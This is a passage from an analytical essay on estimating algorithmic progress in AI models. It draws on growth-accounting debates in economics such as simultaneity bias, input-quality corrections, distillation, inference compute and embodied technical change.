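| 0.154 | 4.3× | 1.4× | 24% |
| 0.203 | 3.0× | 1.0× | 0% |

With an exponent of 0.203, compute explains the whole improvement and the residual vanishes.

The value of the floor matters too, especially for models whose loss is already close to it. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9, and Hoffmann and colleagues used 1.69. Suppose an algorithm lowers the loss from 2.2 to 2.1. With the higher floor, it removes a third of the reducible error, which is equivalent to using 78 times the compute at an exponent of 0.093. With the lower floor, it removes a fifth, equivalent to about 10 times the compute. The difference would be smaller in practice, because fitting a curve with a lower floor also gives a smaller exponent. Gundlach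 and colleagues tried floors from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that the choice affected their results much less than the exponent did. But their models were small, with losses far above the floor, where its exact value matters least.

Weights estimated from benchmark scores are no more settled. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope for each of the three Llama families by fitting a line to only four models. The family with the lowest slope gave the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, because the method attributes to algorithms whatever progress compute does not explain.

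### More productive firms buy more inputs

Economists who distrust income shares have long estimated elasticities by regression, comparing the output of firms that use different amounts of labour and capital. In 1944 Jacob Marschak and William Andrews pointed out that this is difficult because firms choose their inputs using knowledge of their own productivity that economists can't observe.

Schrimpf, in *Estimating Production Functions*, a set of lecture slides, derives the effect for a firm that has a given amount of capital and hires labour to maximise its profit. If e_L is the output elasticity of labour, the firm's choice is

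log L = constant + log A / (1 − e_L)

where A is the productivity the firm expects. With e_L at 0.7, a firm that is 1 per cent more productive than its neighbour hires 3.3 per cent more labour. Its output is also 3.3 per cent higher, of which 1 point comes from its productivity and 2.3 points from the extra hours. An economist who compares the two firms sees output and labour rise in exact proportion and estimates an elasticity of 1, although the true value is 0.7. Economists call this problem simultaneity, because productivity affects inputs and output at the same time. The inflated weight also distorts the residual. When hours are growing, the economist subtracts too much for labour and finds too little productivity growth.

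A standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that shifts the input but is otherwise unrelated to productivity, though good ones are rare. Griliches (1967), in *Production Functions in Manufacturing*, estimated elasticities from 417 averages for industries within American states and considered using labour in earlier years as an instrument. Past labour was so closely correlated with current labour that the estimates hardly changed. He concluded that either simultaneity was not a problem in his data or lagged inputs could not correct it, and that only repeated surveys over time would allow a better treatment.

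Olley and Pakes (1996), in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, used such data on individual plants. Their method infers a plant's productivity from its investment and capital. Of two plants with the same capital, the more productive one invests more because it expects to stay productive for a while. Including a flexible function of investment and capital in the regression therefore controls for productivity, which removes the bias from the coefficient on labour.

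Estimating the capital elasticity takes a second step, because capital is already part of that function. The online chapter *Production Functions and Productivity* explains that the method splits this year's productivity into a part predictable from last year's and a surprise. The firm chose this year's capital a year earlier, before the surprise, so capital and the surprise should be unrelated. The economist chooses the capital elasticity that makes them unrelated.

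Pakes and Olley also corrected for plants that closed. A plant with a lot of capital can survive a bad year that would close a small one, so unproductive plants are more common among the large survivors than among the small ones. Without a correction, capital looks less useful than it is.

Pakes and Olley reported that the new method gave markedly different and more plausible elasticities than traditional methods did. They also found that productivity growth rose after deregulation, mainly because capital moved to the more productive plants. Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) extended the method by inferring productivity from purchases of intermediate inputs, such as materials, rather than from investment.

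These methods rest on assumptions about how firms behave, and economists have not agreed that they solve the simultaneity problem. Griliches and Mairesse (1995), in *Production Functions*, reviewed fifty years of attempts and found that researchers trying to avoid simultaneity had moved to thinner and thinner slices of data, which made other errors worse.

### Laboratories choose their compute

The 2024 study of language models pooled models from many developers and assumed that algorithmic efficiency depended only on the date, so every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI, or xAI having better ones than a university. Anson Ho, a co-author of the study, agreed in his review for Epoch AI that the assumption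 is clearly false and called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Differences between laboratories would do little harm if they were unrelated to compute, since they would only scatter the models around the fitted curve. Whitfill argues that they are related, because a laboratory tests its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how large a training run to pay for. Whitfill calls this selection bias and cites only work on AI, but the problem has the same form as simultaneity in economics.

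Whitfill's correction adds a term ε to the formula for effective data, which becomes D·e^(d·t + ε). As before, D is the quantity of training text, d is the rate of progress and t is time. The new term measures how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for that date. To keep the algebra short, Whitfill ignores the size of the model and the floor, which leaves

log loss = constant − β·log D − β·d·t − β·ε

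A researcher who fits this equation without ε estimates d by dividing the coefficient on time by the coefficient on log D. Because ε is missing from the data, its effect distorts both coefficients.

If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the bias is similar to the one for productive firms. Some of the effect of better algorithms is attributed to data, so β is too large and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. This could easily happen, since the skills needed to assemble a huge dataset often go with skill in designing algorithms. The opposite is also possible. A laboratory with far better algorithms can release the best model without an expensive training run, while a rival with worse algorithms has to make up the difference with scale. β is then too small and the estimate of progress is too high. Economists usually expect more productive firms to buy more inputs,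 but Whitfill considers it hard to know which way the bias runs in AI.

To find out how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated data with the dates and dataset sizes of the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The regression gave an average of 16.5 per cent when the correlation between ε and log D was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the laboratories differ from one another, which Whitfill had to assume.

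Whitfill also compares the 2024 study's β, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from experiments that kept the algorithm fixed, where this bias cannot arise. Because the estimate of progress has β in its denominator, a β nine times too small would make progress look about nine times too fast. The ninefold figure in Ho's review comes from this comparison. Whitfill calls the figure a first pass and says the two values could differ for many other reasons.

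Simple arithmetic suggests that selection cannot explain the whole gap. In Whitfill's formula, the average yearly fall in log loss equals β times the sum of d and the growth of data. The yearly fall is measured, so if β is nine times larger, the sum must be nine times smaller. The 2024 study estimated d at about 0.9 a year, and Whitfill's simulated results imply that datasets grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.95, or 2.6-fold a year. The sum would therefore have to fall from 1.85 to about 0.2. After subtracting 0.95 for data growth, d would be negative, meaning that algorithms got worse every year.

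The value of 0.37 therefore probably does not apply directly to the models in the study. One likely reason is that the experiments measured how fast the reducible error (the loss above the floor) falls, while the study's preferred formula had no floor. At a loss of 3.0 with a floor of 1.8, an exponent of 0.37 for the reducible error is equivalent to only 0.15 for the whole loss. This would shrink the gap from ninefold to about fourfold, so the bias could still be substantial.

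The economists' remedy would be hard to apply here. Pakes and Olley's method requires investment to rise with productivity, and a laboratory that uses less compute because its algorithms are good violates that assumption. The method also needs data on many firms over several years, but only a few companies train the largest models, and many do not disclose their training compute. Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument that changes a laboratory's compute but not the quality of its algorithms. A late delivery of chips would reduce compute, but it would also give the developer good reason to look for more efficient algorithms.

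Ho still thinks that severalfold progress each year is likely, partly because different methods give similar answers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Whitfill notes, the objection applies to almost every estimate based on models that developers chose to build. It applies even to Merali's experiment, which randomly assigned workers to models, because nobody randomly assigned compute to the models' developers.

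### Weights from controlled experiments

Whitfill also suggests taking the weight from experiments. If one team trains the same design at many sizes, the quality of the algorithm cannot vary with compute. This takes a lot of work. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters on the same collection of web text, with the same tokenizer and test data, and kept the network's proportions constant as it grew. For each design, they also tuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters, by trying eight values at each of eleven sizes. Without that tuning, a large model might do badly only because its settings suited a small one.

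The points lie almost exactly on the fitted curve, and the exponent of 0.093 has a statistical margin of error below 0.001. Other published exponents are as high as 0.154, so the precision of one fit shows how well the exponent describes that team's models but very little about models built with other data.

Controlled experiments are also small. The final runs by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight graphics processors and used up to about 10^18 FLOP. The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, which is more than ten thousand times as much. A mistake in the exponent has a larger effect over a longer extrapolation. If the exponent is 10 per cent too high, reaching the error predicted for a model with ten thousand times the compute would really take 2.5 times that model's compute. In a related test, they compared transformers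 with an older design and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction. This moved their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold.

Small controlled experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws which implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models and relatively little on more data. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the wrong exponents in the 2020 paper to experiments that used small models, left some parameters out of the count, and kept a setting for the start of training fixed when it should have changed with scale.

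Tuning remains a weak point, because an exponent has a clear meaning only if each run comes close to the best result possible at its size. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling the older design and warn that more thorough tuning might improve it. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and repeating that search for every design and size would cost too much.

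The Llama families are a compromise. Meta trained them at a realistic scale, and the shared recipe within each family largely avoids the bias that Whitfill describes. But a slope fitted to four models is imprecise, the slopes differ between the three families, and applying their average to other companies' models assumes that compute was equally useful to every company.

Better weights would have to come from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give their research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, as a cheaper alternative, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. These methods would give weights for research effort. The best-measured weights for training leave out post-training, and developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training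 in which a model practises tasks and receives a score for its answers.

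## What does the residual contain besides better algorithms?

Even if compute were weighted perfectly, the residual would mix better algorithms with every input that nobody counted. Jorgenson and Griliches faced the same problem in their dispute with Denison, mentioned earlier. The details of that dispute provide useful tests for deciding whether a gain belongs with the inputs or with the residual.

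### How the residual almost disappeared

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, studied the private American economy from 1945 to 1965. They started with two crude measures of input, the number of people at work and the value of the capital stock at constant prices, and then made five successive corrections. The table gives average growth in per cent a year after each correction.

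| Stage | Output | Inputs | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 3.49 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Weights that change over time | 3.39 | 1.84 | 1.49 |
| Prices of capital goods | 3.59 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
| Utilisation of capital and labour | 3.59 | 2.57 | 0.96 |
| Types of capital | 3.59 | 2.97 | 0.58 |
| Schooling of workers | 3.59 | 3.47 | 0.10 |

Inputs accounted for 52 per cent of growth at the start and 97 per cent at the end. The residual differs from output minus inputs by up to 0.06 points because of rounding.

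Statisticians estimate the quantity of machines and buildings firms buy by dividing the amount spent by a price index. If the index rises too fast, the measured quantity grows too slowly. The official index for buildings followed the cost of wages and materials, so it missed any improvement in how efficiently builders worked. For highways, that cost rose by 67 per cent between 1947 and 1959, while the price of finished road rose by only 22 per cent. Jorgenson and Griliches corrected for this by using prices of finished structures. They had less evidence for equipment, so they used the price index for consumer durables, which rose by 23 per cent over the same years, while the official equipment index rose by 58 per cent.

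This correction lowered the residual by only 0.08 points because new machines are part of output as well as input. If investment and the error in the price index both grow steadily, the error in the residual is

error in the growth of the price index × (capital's share of income − investment's share of output)

Suppose the price index for investment goods rises 1 percentage point a year too fast, capital earns 35 per cent of income and investment makes up 15 per cent of output. The statistician then subtracts 0.35 points too little for capital but also understates output growth by 0.15 points, so the residual is 0.20 points too high.

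The utilisation correction assumes that output depends on how many hours machines run, not how many a firm owns. Murray Foss had estimated these hours for American factories from the horsepower of their electric motors and the power the motors consumed. From his figures and a later update, Jorgenson and Griliches calculated that machine use had risen by about 1.7 per cent a year, and applied the trend to all capital. This lowered the residual by 0.60 points. Replacing the number of workers with hours worked, adjusted for how hard people work in a shorter week, raised it by 0.15 points.

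Their treatment of different types of capital depends on rental prices. A firm that buys $100 of warehouse and $100 of lorry has spent the same on each, but the lorry wears out sooner and must earn more each year to be worth buying. Ignoring taxes, the rental price is

purchase price × (rate of return + rate of replacement − rate of capital gain)

A $100 warehouse that loses 3 per cent of its value a year must earn $13 a year to return 10 per cent, assuming no capital gains, and a $100 lorry that loses 20 per cent must earn $30. Weighting capital by purchase price treats the two as equal, and so understates the growth of capital when short-lived equipment grows fastest. Weighting by these required earnings, called rental prices, lowered the residual from 0.96 to 0.58.

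The final correction weighted workers by their wages, just as capital had been weighted by its rental prices. In 1963, men with four years of college earned 1.57 times the average, and men with less than five years of schooling earned 0.41 times. If wages reflect what workers produce, the spread of schooling raised the productivity of an average hour of work by roughly 0.6 to 1.2 per cent a year, depending on the period.

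Jorgenson and Griliches argued that knowledge accumulates as other capital does, at a cost, and did not conclude that it was unimportant. They also required separate evidence, such as the relative prices of different goods, for each correction for quality. Without it, an economist could call any unexplained growth an improvement in the quality of inputs, and the residual would be zero by definition.

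### Denison's objections

Denison had estimated that productivity added 1.37 percentage points a year to growth. His critique, *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*, traced the gap between that figure and the original article's 0.10 to its sources. The US government's Office of Business Economics published the critique in May 1969 alongside a reprint of the article.

Some of it came from the choice of years. The output figures for 1945 to 1948 are unreliable because the government was lifting wartime price controls. Over 1950 to 1962, the period Denison had studied, the method of Jorgenson and Griliches gave a residual of 0.30. It gave 0.01 for 1950 to 1961 and 2.01 for 1961 to 1965, a difference too large for the business cycle alone to explain. Jorgenson and Griliches themselves had reported that starting in 1953 raised their final figure to 0.72.

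Once Denison had matched the years and definitions, 1.01 points remained, and the utilisation correction accounted for 0.58 of them. The evidence for that correction covered only factory machinery driven by electric motors, which made up at most 1.4 per cent of the economy's total input. Even if that machinery's hours of use had grown by 1.6 per cent a year, it would have added about 0.03 points to the growth of inputs. The remaining 0.55 came from assuming that the hours of every other kind of capital, from office furniture to houses, had grown at the same rate. He asked of farmland, "have the seasons changed?" The trend was also doubtful, because the growth rate for the years up to 1954 was measured from 1939, when the Depression had left many machines idle.

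He also doubted that longer machine hours should count as extra capital. In his example, two industries each own $1 million of equipment. One runs it for 120 hours a week and the other for 40. Competition for investment gives both the same return, say 10 per cent, so the equipment contributes $100,000 a year in each. If half the second industry's equipment moves to the first, the total contribution is still $200,000, but machine hours rise by 25 per cent. A correction based on hours would record more capital input even though the equipment's contribution had not changed. Hours may also rise because firms buy more reliable machines, whose higher price already counts as more capital, or because they hire more mechanics, who already count as labour.

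Denison accepted the new prices for buildings but not those for equipment. Cars were the only important product in both price indexes, and the official statistics already used the same price for cars bought by firms and by families. The rest of the consumer index reflected mass-produced radios and kitchen appliances, while much industrial equipment was built in small numbers or to order. Both sides estimated that schooling raised the quality of labour by 0.75 per cent a year. Denison's reconciliation left a difference of 0.33 points that he could not assign to any particular cause.

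Ramey (2021), in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, recounts that Jorgenson and Griliches revised their study and credited productivity with much more of the growth. This brought the two sides closer over the next few years, although they still disagreed about how to treat capital. Griliches (1988), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, reviewed the criticisms of the 1967 paper, especially of its utilisation adjustment, and still sympathised with its main argument.

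The original figures give Denison some support. Over 1950 to 1962, the corrections lowered the residual from about 1.8 per cent a year to 0.3. Without the utilisation correction, which accounts for 0.58 percentage points, the residual would be about 0.9. The other corrections therefore still removed half of the original residual, although Denison rejected some of those too.

### Why a small residual can hide a lot of technical change

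Robert Gordon and Dan Usher replied that even if the 1967 figures had been right, a small residual would not have meant that technical change was small. Usher's *The Meaning and Measurement of Aggregate Technical Change* rejected the implications others had drawn from the evidence and defended most of what earlier studies had inferred.

Improving the measurement of inputs moves some technical change out of the residual and into the contribution of inputs. If engineers design a machine that does twice the work at the same price, and statisticians count it as two machines, capital grows and the residual does not, though the invention is just as important either way. Denison therefore wanted the contribution of capital to mean the growth that more investment would bring, and the contribution of knowledge to mean the growth that comes from knowing more. He called crediting capital with the work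 of inventors "an invitation to misinterpretation".

Later economists nevertheless found large investments that the accounts had missed. In *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel pointed out that firms spend money on research, software, design and staff training for the same reason they buy lorries, to produce more later. The national accounts had treated most of this spending as a running cost, like electricity. The three economists counted it as investment in a stock of intangible capital that wears out over time.

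Counting research and training as things that firms produce raised both output and input, as with the prices of machines. For American business outside farming, it raised the estimate of growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2003 from 2.78 to 3.09 per cent a year. The residual fell from 1.42 to 1.08 per cent, and its share of the growth fell from 51 to 35 per cent. Part of the original residual was the return on projects that firms had paid for.

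### Uncounted inputs to an AI model

Applying these tests to AI is again an analogy. The usual estimate of algorithmic progress counts only the compute used in the training run, and sometimes the quantity of text. A gain belongs with the uncounted inputs if developers had to give up something scarce to get it and a developer with no new ideas could get more of it by spending more. It belongs with better methods if anyone can reuse it at little cost. In either case, the evidence for its size has to come from something other than the residual itself.

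Some uncounted inputs raise separate problems, especially the compute that developers use for experiments. Researchers who estimate training compute from the number of chips and the length of a run also have to guess how heavily the chips were used, a smaller version of the argument over electric motors.

#### Data quality

Measuring a training set by its length counts a page of advertisements the same as a page of a textbook, just as counting hours of work ignores schooling. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to language models in 2024, cleaner text raises the rate at which "effective" data grows, so it appears as algorithmic progress. The residual in the 2025 work on benchmark scores also explicitly covers algorithms and data together. Gundlach and colleagues used the same text for every model, so better data could not affect their comparison of designs. Estimates of algorithmic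 progress therefore differ in whether they include better data.

In a 2025 essay, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge went further and credited data with most of the gain that researchers usually attribute to algorithms.

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project by Jeffrey Li and colleagues, allows a direct test. It fixes the model and training procedure, so researchers change only the text they select from a common pool of web pages. This measures differences in text quality without using the residual, as relative wages did for schooling. In comparisons of this kind, the best datasets reduce the compute needed by up to a factor of 10, but most web datasets are within a factor of 3 of each other.

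The 2024 study of language models estimated 2.7-fold progress a year. At that rate, a factor of 3 equals about 13 months of progress and a factor of 10 about 28 months. The study put the total gain from 2014 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold. On a log scale, a factor of 3 would be 11 per cent of that gain and a factor of 10 would be 23 per cent.

These figures fall well short of Millidge's "most", but they don't refute his claim. They compare collections of web text, leaving out the textbooks, purchased archives, expert answers and machine-written text that developers now also use. The datasets are also recent, so the differences among them probably understate the change since 2014.

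Whether better data is an input depends on where it came from. A rule for filtering web pages is a method. The best filter in the DataComp-LM study was a simple classifier that cost very little to run, and any developer can copy it. Answers that doctors and programmers write for a fee are an input, because a developer can buy more of them without having any new ideas. A growth accountant could treat such a collection as Corrado and her co-authors treated research, as a stock that a company pays for once and uses in several models. But developers publish little about what they spend on data, so outsiders can't estimate the stock's size.

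#### Distillation

A developer that uses distillation usually reports only the small model's compute. The larger model that supplies the examples, called the teacher, is uncounted capital, so its contribution ends up in the residual.

Suppose an older model needed 20 units of compute to reach a certain score. A new model reaches it with 5 units after learning from examples written by a teacher model. Training the teacher took 100 units, and writing the examples took 2. The usual calculation divides 20 by 5 to get fourfold progress. Counting the examples raises the new model's total to 7 units and lowers progress to 2.9-fold. If the developer uses the teacher to train fifty such models, each model's fair share of the teacher's training is 2 units, which brings the total to 9 and progress to 2.2-fold. If the developer uses it for this model alone, the total is 107 units and efficiency has fallen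 by more than a factor of five. Jorgenson and Griliches similarly argued that users should be charged for a machine's services in a given year, not its whole purchase price. A teacher's compute is harder to divide because teachers may also serve paying customers.

OpenAI reported that it trained its gpt-oss models with distillation and reinforcement learning. The earlier comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which gave algorithmic progress of a factor of 2 to 5 per year, therefore counts some of the compute that went into larger models as algorithmic progress.

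A more extreme case is *s1*, a 2025 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on 1,000 questions, with worked solutions from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors, or about seven processor-hours, and the resulting model did better than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Counting only those seven hours would make the efficiency gain enormous, but nearly all the compute behind the result went into the models from Alibaba and Google.

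Distillation is itself an algorithmic advance, since someone had to discover that a small model learns well from a large model's answers. But it requires a teacher model, and most of what it transfers took a lot of compute to produce. To estimate how much distillation inflates measured algorithmic progress, researchers would need each teacher's training compute and the number of models that learned from it. Developers rarely publish either, so the size of the error is unknown, though it should be largest for catch-up progress.

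#### Post-training

For a few years, post-training used so little compute that most developers could ignore it. In 2023, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, by Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, reviewed ways to improve a finished model, such as further training on examples, better prompts and access to tools. Most of the techniques gave the same improvement as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some the same as a twentyfold increase. Further training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original run.

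On those numbers, post-training was a better method, and counting its compute would have changed almost nothing. But each estimate applies only to benchmarks on which the technique helps, and two techniques that are each worth a factor of 5 may together be worth much less than a factor of 25. The review also left out the skilled labour of writing example answers and judging a model's replies, which FLOP counts don't include.

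Post-training has since come to use a lot of compute because of reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the initial training on text. If a developer increases reinforcement learning compute from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of initial training compute, and the initial training stays the same size, total training compute roughly doubles. Anyone who counts only the initial training attributes the gains from that doubling to algorithms. This may help explain Ho's observation that models improved in the year before his February 2026 review without much growth in training compute.

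Adding reinforcement learning compute to initial training compute is not obviously right either. If developers divide their budget well, the last FLOP of each improves the model equally, and a plain sum is a reasonable approximation for small changes. But in 2023 most developers had not yet learned how to use much reinforcement learning, so its small share of the budget doesn't show how valuable it would have been. The growth since then reflects both more compute and a better understanding of how to use it, and a FLOP count alone can't separate the two.

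#### Compute spent when the model is used

The residual includes gains from inference compute, which is not part of training compute. A model that reasons through a problem before answering can use more compute per question than one that replies at once. If a developer raises a model's score by letting it work longer, the usual calculation attributes the gain to better algorithms, even though users are paying for an extra input.

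*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) gives the best measurement of the exchange between training and inference compute. Jones trained many programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board, and varied both their training and how far they searched ahead before each move. A tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in compute during play, so one per cent more inference compute had the same effect as about 0.85 per cent more training compute. At that rate, a program that searched 100 times as much would play as well as one with 50 times the training.

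That rate cannot be assumed to hold for language models, which do not search a game tree and may gain much less from extra steps. In the *s1* experiments, Muennighoff and his co-authors made their model keep reasoning at points where it would otherwise have stopped. Its score on a hard mathematics exam rose from 50 to 57 per cent with no further training, then levelled off. The improvement came from inference compute, at least within that one model.

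Across generations of models, the division between compute and algorithms is less clear. A 2020 model would have achieved little by working a hundred times as long, because nobody had trained it to check its steps and recover from mistakes. The extra compute became useful only when developers learned to teach these skills. The gain therefore depends on the compute and the training method together, so the share credited to each depends on which is counted first, as it did in Solow's calculation.

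The Epoch Capabilities Index and most published trends in training compute do not adjust for inference compute. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing the training compute of models that reach the same score with the same amount of inference compute. If a newer model still needed less training compute, that would be better evidence that algorithms had improved.

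## Can progress built into new machines be separated from the number of machines?

Developers could remove some of the errors in measured algorithmic progress by publishing what they spend on data, teacher models and inference. But better records would not settle how to count machines when newer ones are better than older ones. An economist who knows how many machines a factory owns and what each one cost still has to decide how much capital they add up to.

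The difficulty comes from embodied technical change, which is built into new equipment, such as a faster loom. Disembodied technical change raises the output of all equipment, old and new, as when a manager finds a quicker way to route work through a factory. *The "Embodiment" Controversy* (Hercowitz, 1997) describes a 1960s dispute between Solow and Jorgenson over how important embodied change was. The dispute matters for policy as well as accounting because embodied progress cannot raise output without investment.

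### Solow's vintage model

Solow's 1957 calculation treated all technical change as disembodied, meaning that a rise in A raises the yield of a forty-year-old lathe by the same proportion as that of a new one. Three years later Solow criticised this assumption. In a passage quoted in *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001), he wrote that it was "as if all technical progress were something like time-and-motion study". He thought most innovations have no effect until someone builds them into new equipment.

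His 1960 model therefore keeps track of each machine's vintage, the year in which it was new. Output depends on capital and labour, with no A in front:

Y = F(K, L)

Progress enters through K, which is a sum over all past years:

K = sum of (investment in that year × q in that year × fraction not yet worn out)

Investment is what firms spend on machines, measured in the consumer goods given up. The factor q is the amount of machine capacity that a unit of spending buys in a given year, and it rises as designs improve. Each machine keeps the q of the year it was built, so the capital stock improves only as new machines join it and old ones wear out.

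Suppose a workshop has ten machines and replaces one each year with a new model that costs the same and does twice the work. Measured in old machines, its capacity rises by one each year, from 10 to 20 after ten years. If the owner stops buying after four years, capacity stays at 14, however good newer models become. A better layout that doubled the work of every old machine would have raised capacity to 20 at once, without any purchase.

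Adding different kinds of machines into a single capital stock K requires strong assumptions, and economists have disputed whether it is possible at all. The vintage model raises a separate question even when the machines differ only in speed.

### Ten machines replaced by ten better ones

Suppose the workshop is fully automatic, so machines are its only input, and each old machine makes 100 parts a day. Replacing all ten with new machines raises output from 1,000 to 2,000 parts a day.

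An economist who counts machines finds ten before and ten after. The input is unchanged, so the residual accounts for all the growth, and TFP doubles from 100 parts per machine to 200. An economist who counts capacity finds that capital has doubled, from the equivalent of ten old machines to twenty. Each unit of capacity still makes 100 parts, so TFP is unchanged and the residual is zero.

The two economists agree about what happened in the workshop, and both would forecast that an eleventh new machine would add 200 parts a day. If the workshop also had workers and capital's share were 0.3, doubling the capacity would raise output by about 23 per cent, and the economists would disagree about whether to attribute the increase to capital or to TFP. By analogy, AI researchers who measure training compute in FLOP instead of chips are counting capacity, though the economists in this dispute were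 not writing about AI.

When capital is counted by capacity, the invention shows up at the firm that builds the machines, which now makes twice the capacity from the same labour and steel. If statisticians measure that firm's output in capacity too, TFP in machine-building has doubled. If the new machines had instead needed twice the labour and steel, and had cost twice as much, TFP would not have risen anywhere, and the workshop would just have bought more capital. To tell a better machine from a bigger one, an economist therefore needs to know what the machines cost as well as what they do.

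### What output data cannot show

Jorgenson (1966), in *The Embodiment Hypothesis*, argued that data on output, investment and hours do not reveal whether progress was embodied in new machines or disembodied. In the summary given by Harper (2003) in *Technology and the Theory of Vintage Aggregation*, Solow's two models, one for each kind of progress, are indistinguishable if everything grows at constant rates.

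For example, suppose capital's share is 0.3, the number of machines grows by 2 per cent a year, and each year's new machines are 3 per cent better than the last. Eventually the average machine also improves by 3 per cent a year, because it stays the same number of years behind the newest. Capacity then grows by about 5 per cent a year and adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points to output growth. Someone who believes that all machines are alike will say that capital grew by 2 per cent and added 0.6 points, and that better methods added the other 0.9. Both accounts predict the same output every year, so output data can't decide between them, though evidence on the quality of the machines themselves would.

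An interruption in investment can distinguish embodied progress from better methods only if the economist already knows how fast machines wear out. If firms stop buying machines for five years, embodied progress stops having any effect, while better methods should go on adding 0.9 points a year. But the machines firms already own keep wearing out during those years, and in 1968 Robert Hall showed how much depends on that rate.

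In Harper's account, Hall wrote a machine's efficiency as the product of three factors. One depends on the current date and captures disembodied progress, one depends on the machine's age and captures wear, and one depends on its vintage and captures embodied progress. A machine's age is the date minus its vintage, so any two of these determine the third, and nobody can estimate the three effects separately from the data.

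The table gives three explanations of the same machines. The figures are percentage changes in efficiency, treated as logarithms so that they add up.

| Explanation | Each later vintage | Each year of age | Each calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better machines only | +3 | −9 | 0 |
| Better methods only | 0 | −12 | +3 |
| Some of both | +1 | −11 | +2 |

A machine built in year 4 is six years old in year 10. If only machines improve, it differs from a new machine in year 0 by 3 × 4 − 9 × 6 = −42. If only methods improve, the difference is 3 × 10 − 12 × 6 = −42, and the mixture also gives −42. All three explanations give the same value for every machine in every year, however much firms invest, so a slump in investment cannot distinguish them.

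Hall suggested measuring wear directly, since economists can observe it more easily than progress, and then treating all the remaining change as one kind of technical change. Whether to call it embodied or disembodied is then a choice. The problem applies to constant rates of progress. If designs began to improve faster after 1973, for example, the efficiency of later machines would depart from the earlier trend. Economists could use efficiency data to detect the change in the rate, but not to determine what the rate had been before.

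### Denison's objection

In 1964, Denison called the embodied question "of little importance for policy in the United States", a remark that Greenwood and Jovanovic quote. He had calculated that a one-year change in the average age of capital would have little effect on output.

Greenwood and Jovanovic use an output elasticity of 0.17 for equipment. If new equipment improves by 3 per cent a year, making the whole stock one year younger gives firms 3 per cent more capacity and therefore about 0.5 per cent more output. This gain comes once, and firms would need a long period of unusually heavy investment to get it.

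Greenwood and Jovanovic reply that Denison missed the point, because different models of how machines improve imply different policies. A subsidy for making machines leaves people better off if the makers learn from each other's experience, but if each maker keeps the full benefit of what it learns, the subsidy may speed up growth and leave people worse off. This is a good reason to study how machine-makers learn, but the division between embodied and disembodied progress doesn't show which kind of learning takes place, so their reply doesn't refute Denison's arithmetic.

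Denison's conclusion is weaker for countries that tax or restrict equipment heavily. *Quantifying Embodied Technological Change*, by Sakellaris and Wilson, cites work by Jovanovic and Rob in which obstacles to investment do much more damage when progress is embodied. It also cites Eaton and Kortum, who traced about a quarter of the productivity differences between countries to the relative price of equipment, and about half of that quarter to trade barriers. Denison's figure also depends on how fast equipment improves. The same calculation gives a gain of about 2 per cent of output if equipment improves by 12 per cent a year instead of 3.

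### Measuring quality by price

Economists have mostly used prices as independent evidence of quality. Manufacturers often sell last year's design alongside this year's, which lets economists compare the prices of two machines that are both new and on sale on the same date. Harper explains that neither age nor date can then account for a difference in price. If the new design costs $1,200 and the old one $1,000, buyers presumably expect 20 per cent more from the new design, and a statistician counts it as 1.2 old machines.

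A quality-adjusted price index tracks the price of a fixed design from one year to the next. If a design cost $1,100 last year and costs $1,000 this year, the index falls by 9 per cent. Consider a firm that bought ten machines of the latest design each year, spending $11,000 last year and $12,000 this year. Dividing this year's spending by the old design's current price gives the equivalent of 12 old machines, so the statistician records a 20 per cent rise in the quantity of equipment bought.

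Harper, who worked on productivity statistics at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, warns that a price gap may exaggerate the difference in quality. Buyers pay for what they expect a machine to earn over its whole life, and an older design will probably become obsolete sooner. Part of the $200 in the example may reflect the older design's shorter life instead of any difference in what the machines can do today.

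The most influential price data came from Robert Gordon, whose 1990 study gave quality-adjusted prices for 22 types of equipment, many of them taken from the Sears catalogue. Hulten's *Growth Accounting When Technical Change is Embodied in Capital* (1992) combines these prices with the usual growth accounting for American manufacturing from 1949 to 1983. According to Sakellaris and Wilson, Hulten compared Gordon's index with the official one and concluded that equipment improved by 3.44 per cent a year. He attributed as much as 20 per cent of TFP growth to embodied change, and found that the best equipment may have been up to 23 per cent more efficient than the average, or about six years ahead at that annual rate of improvement.

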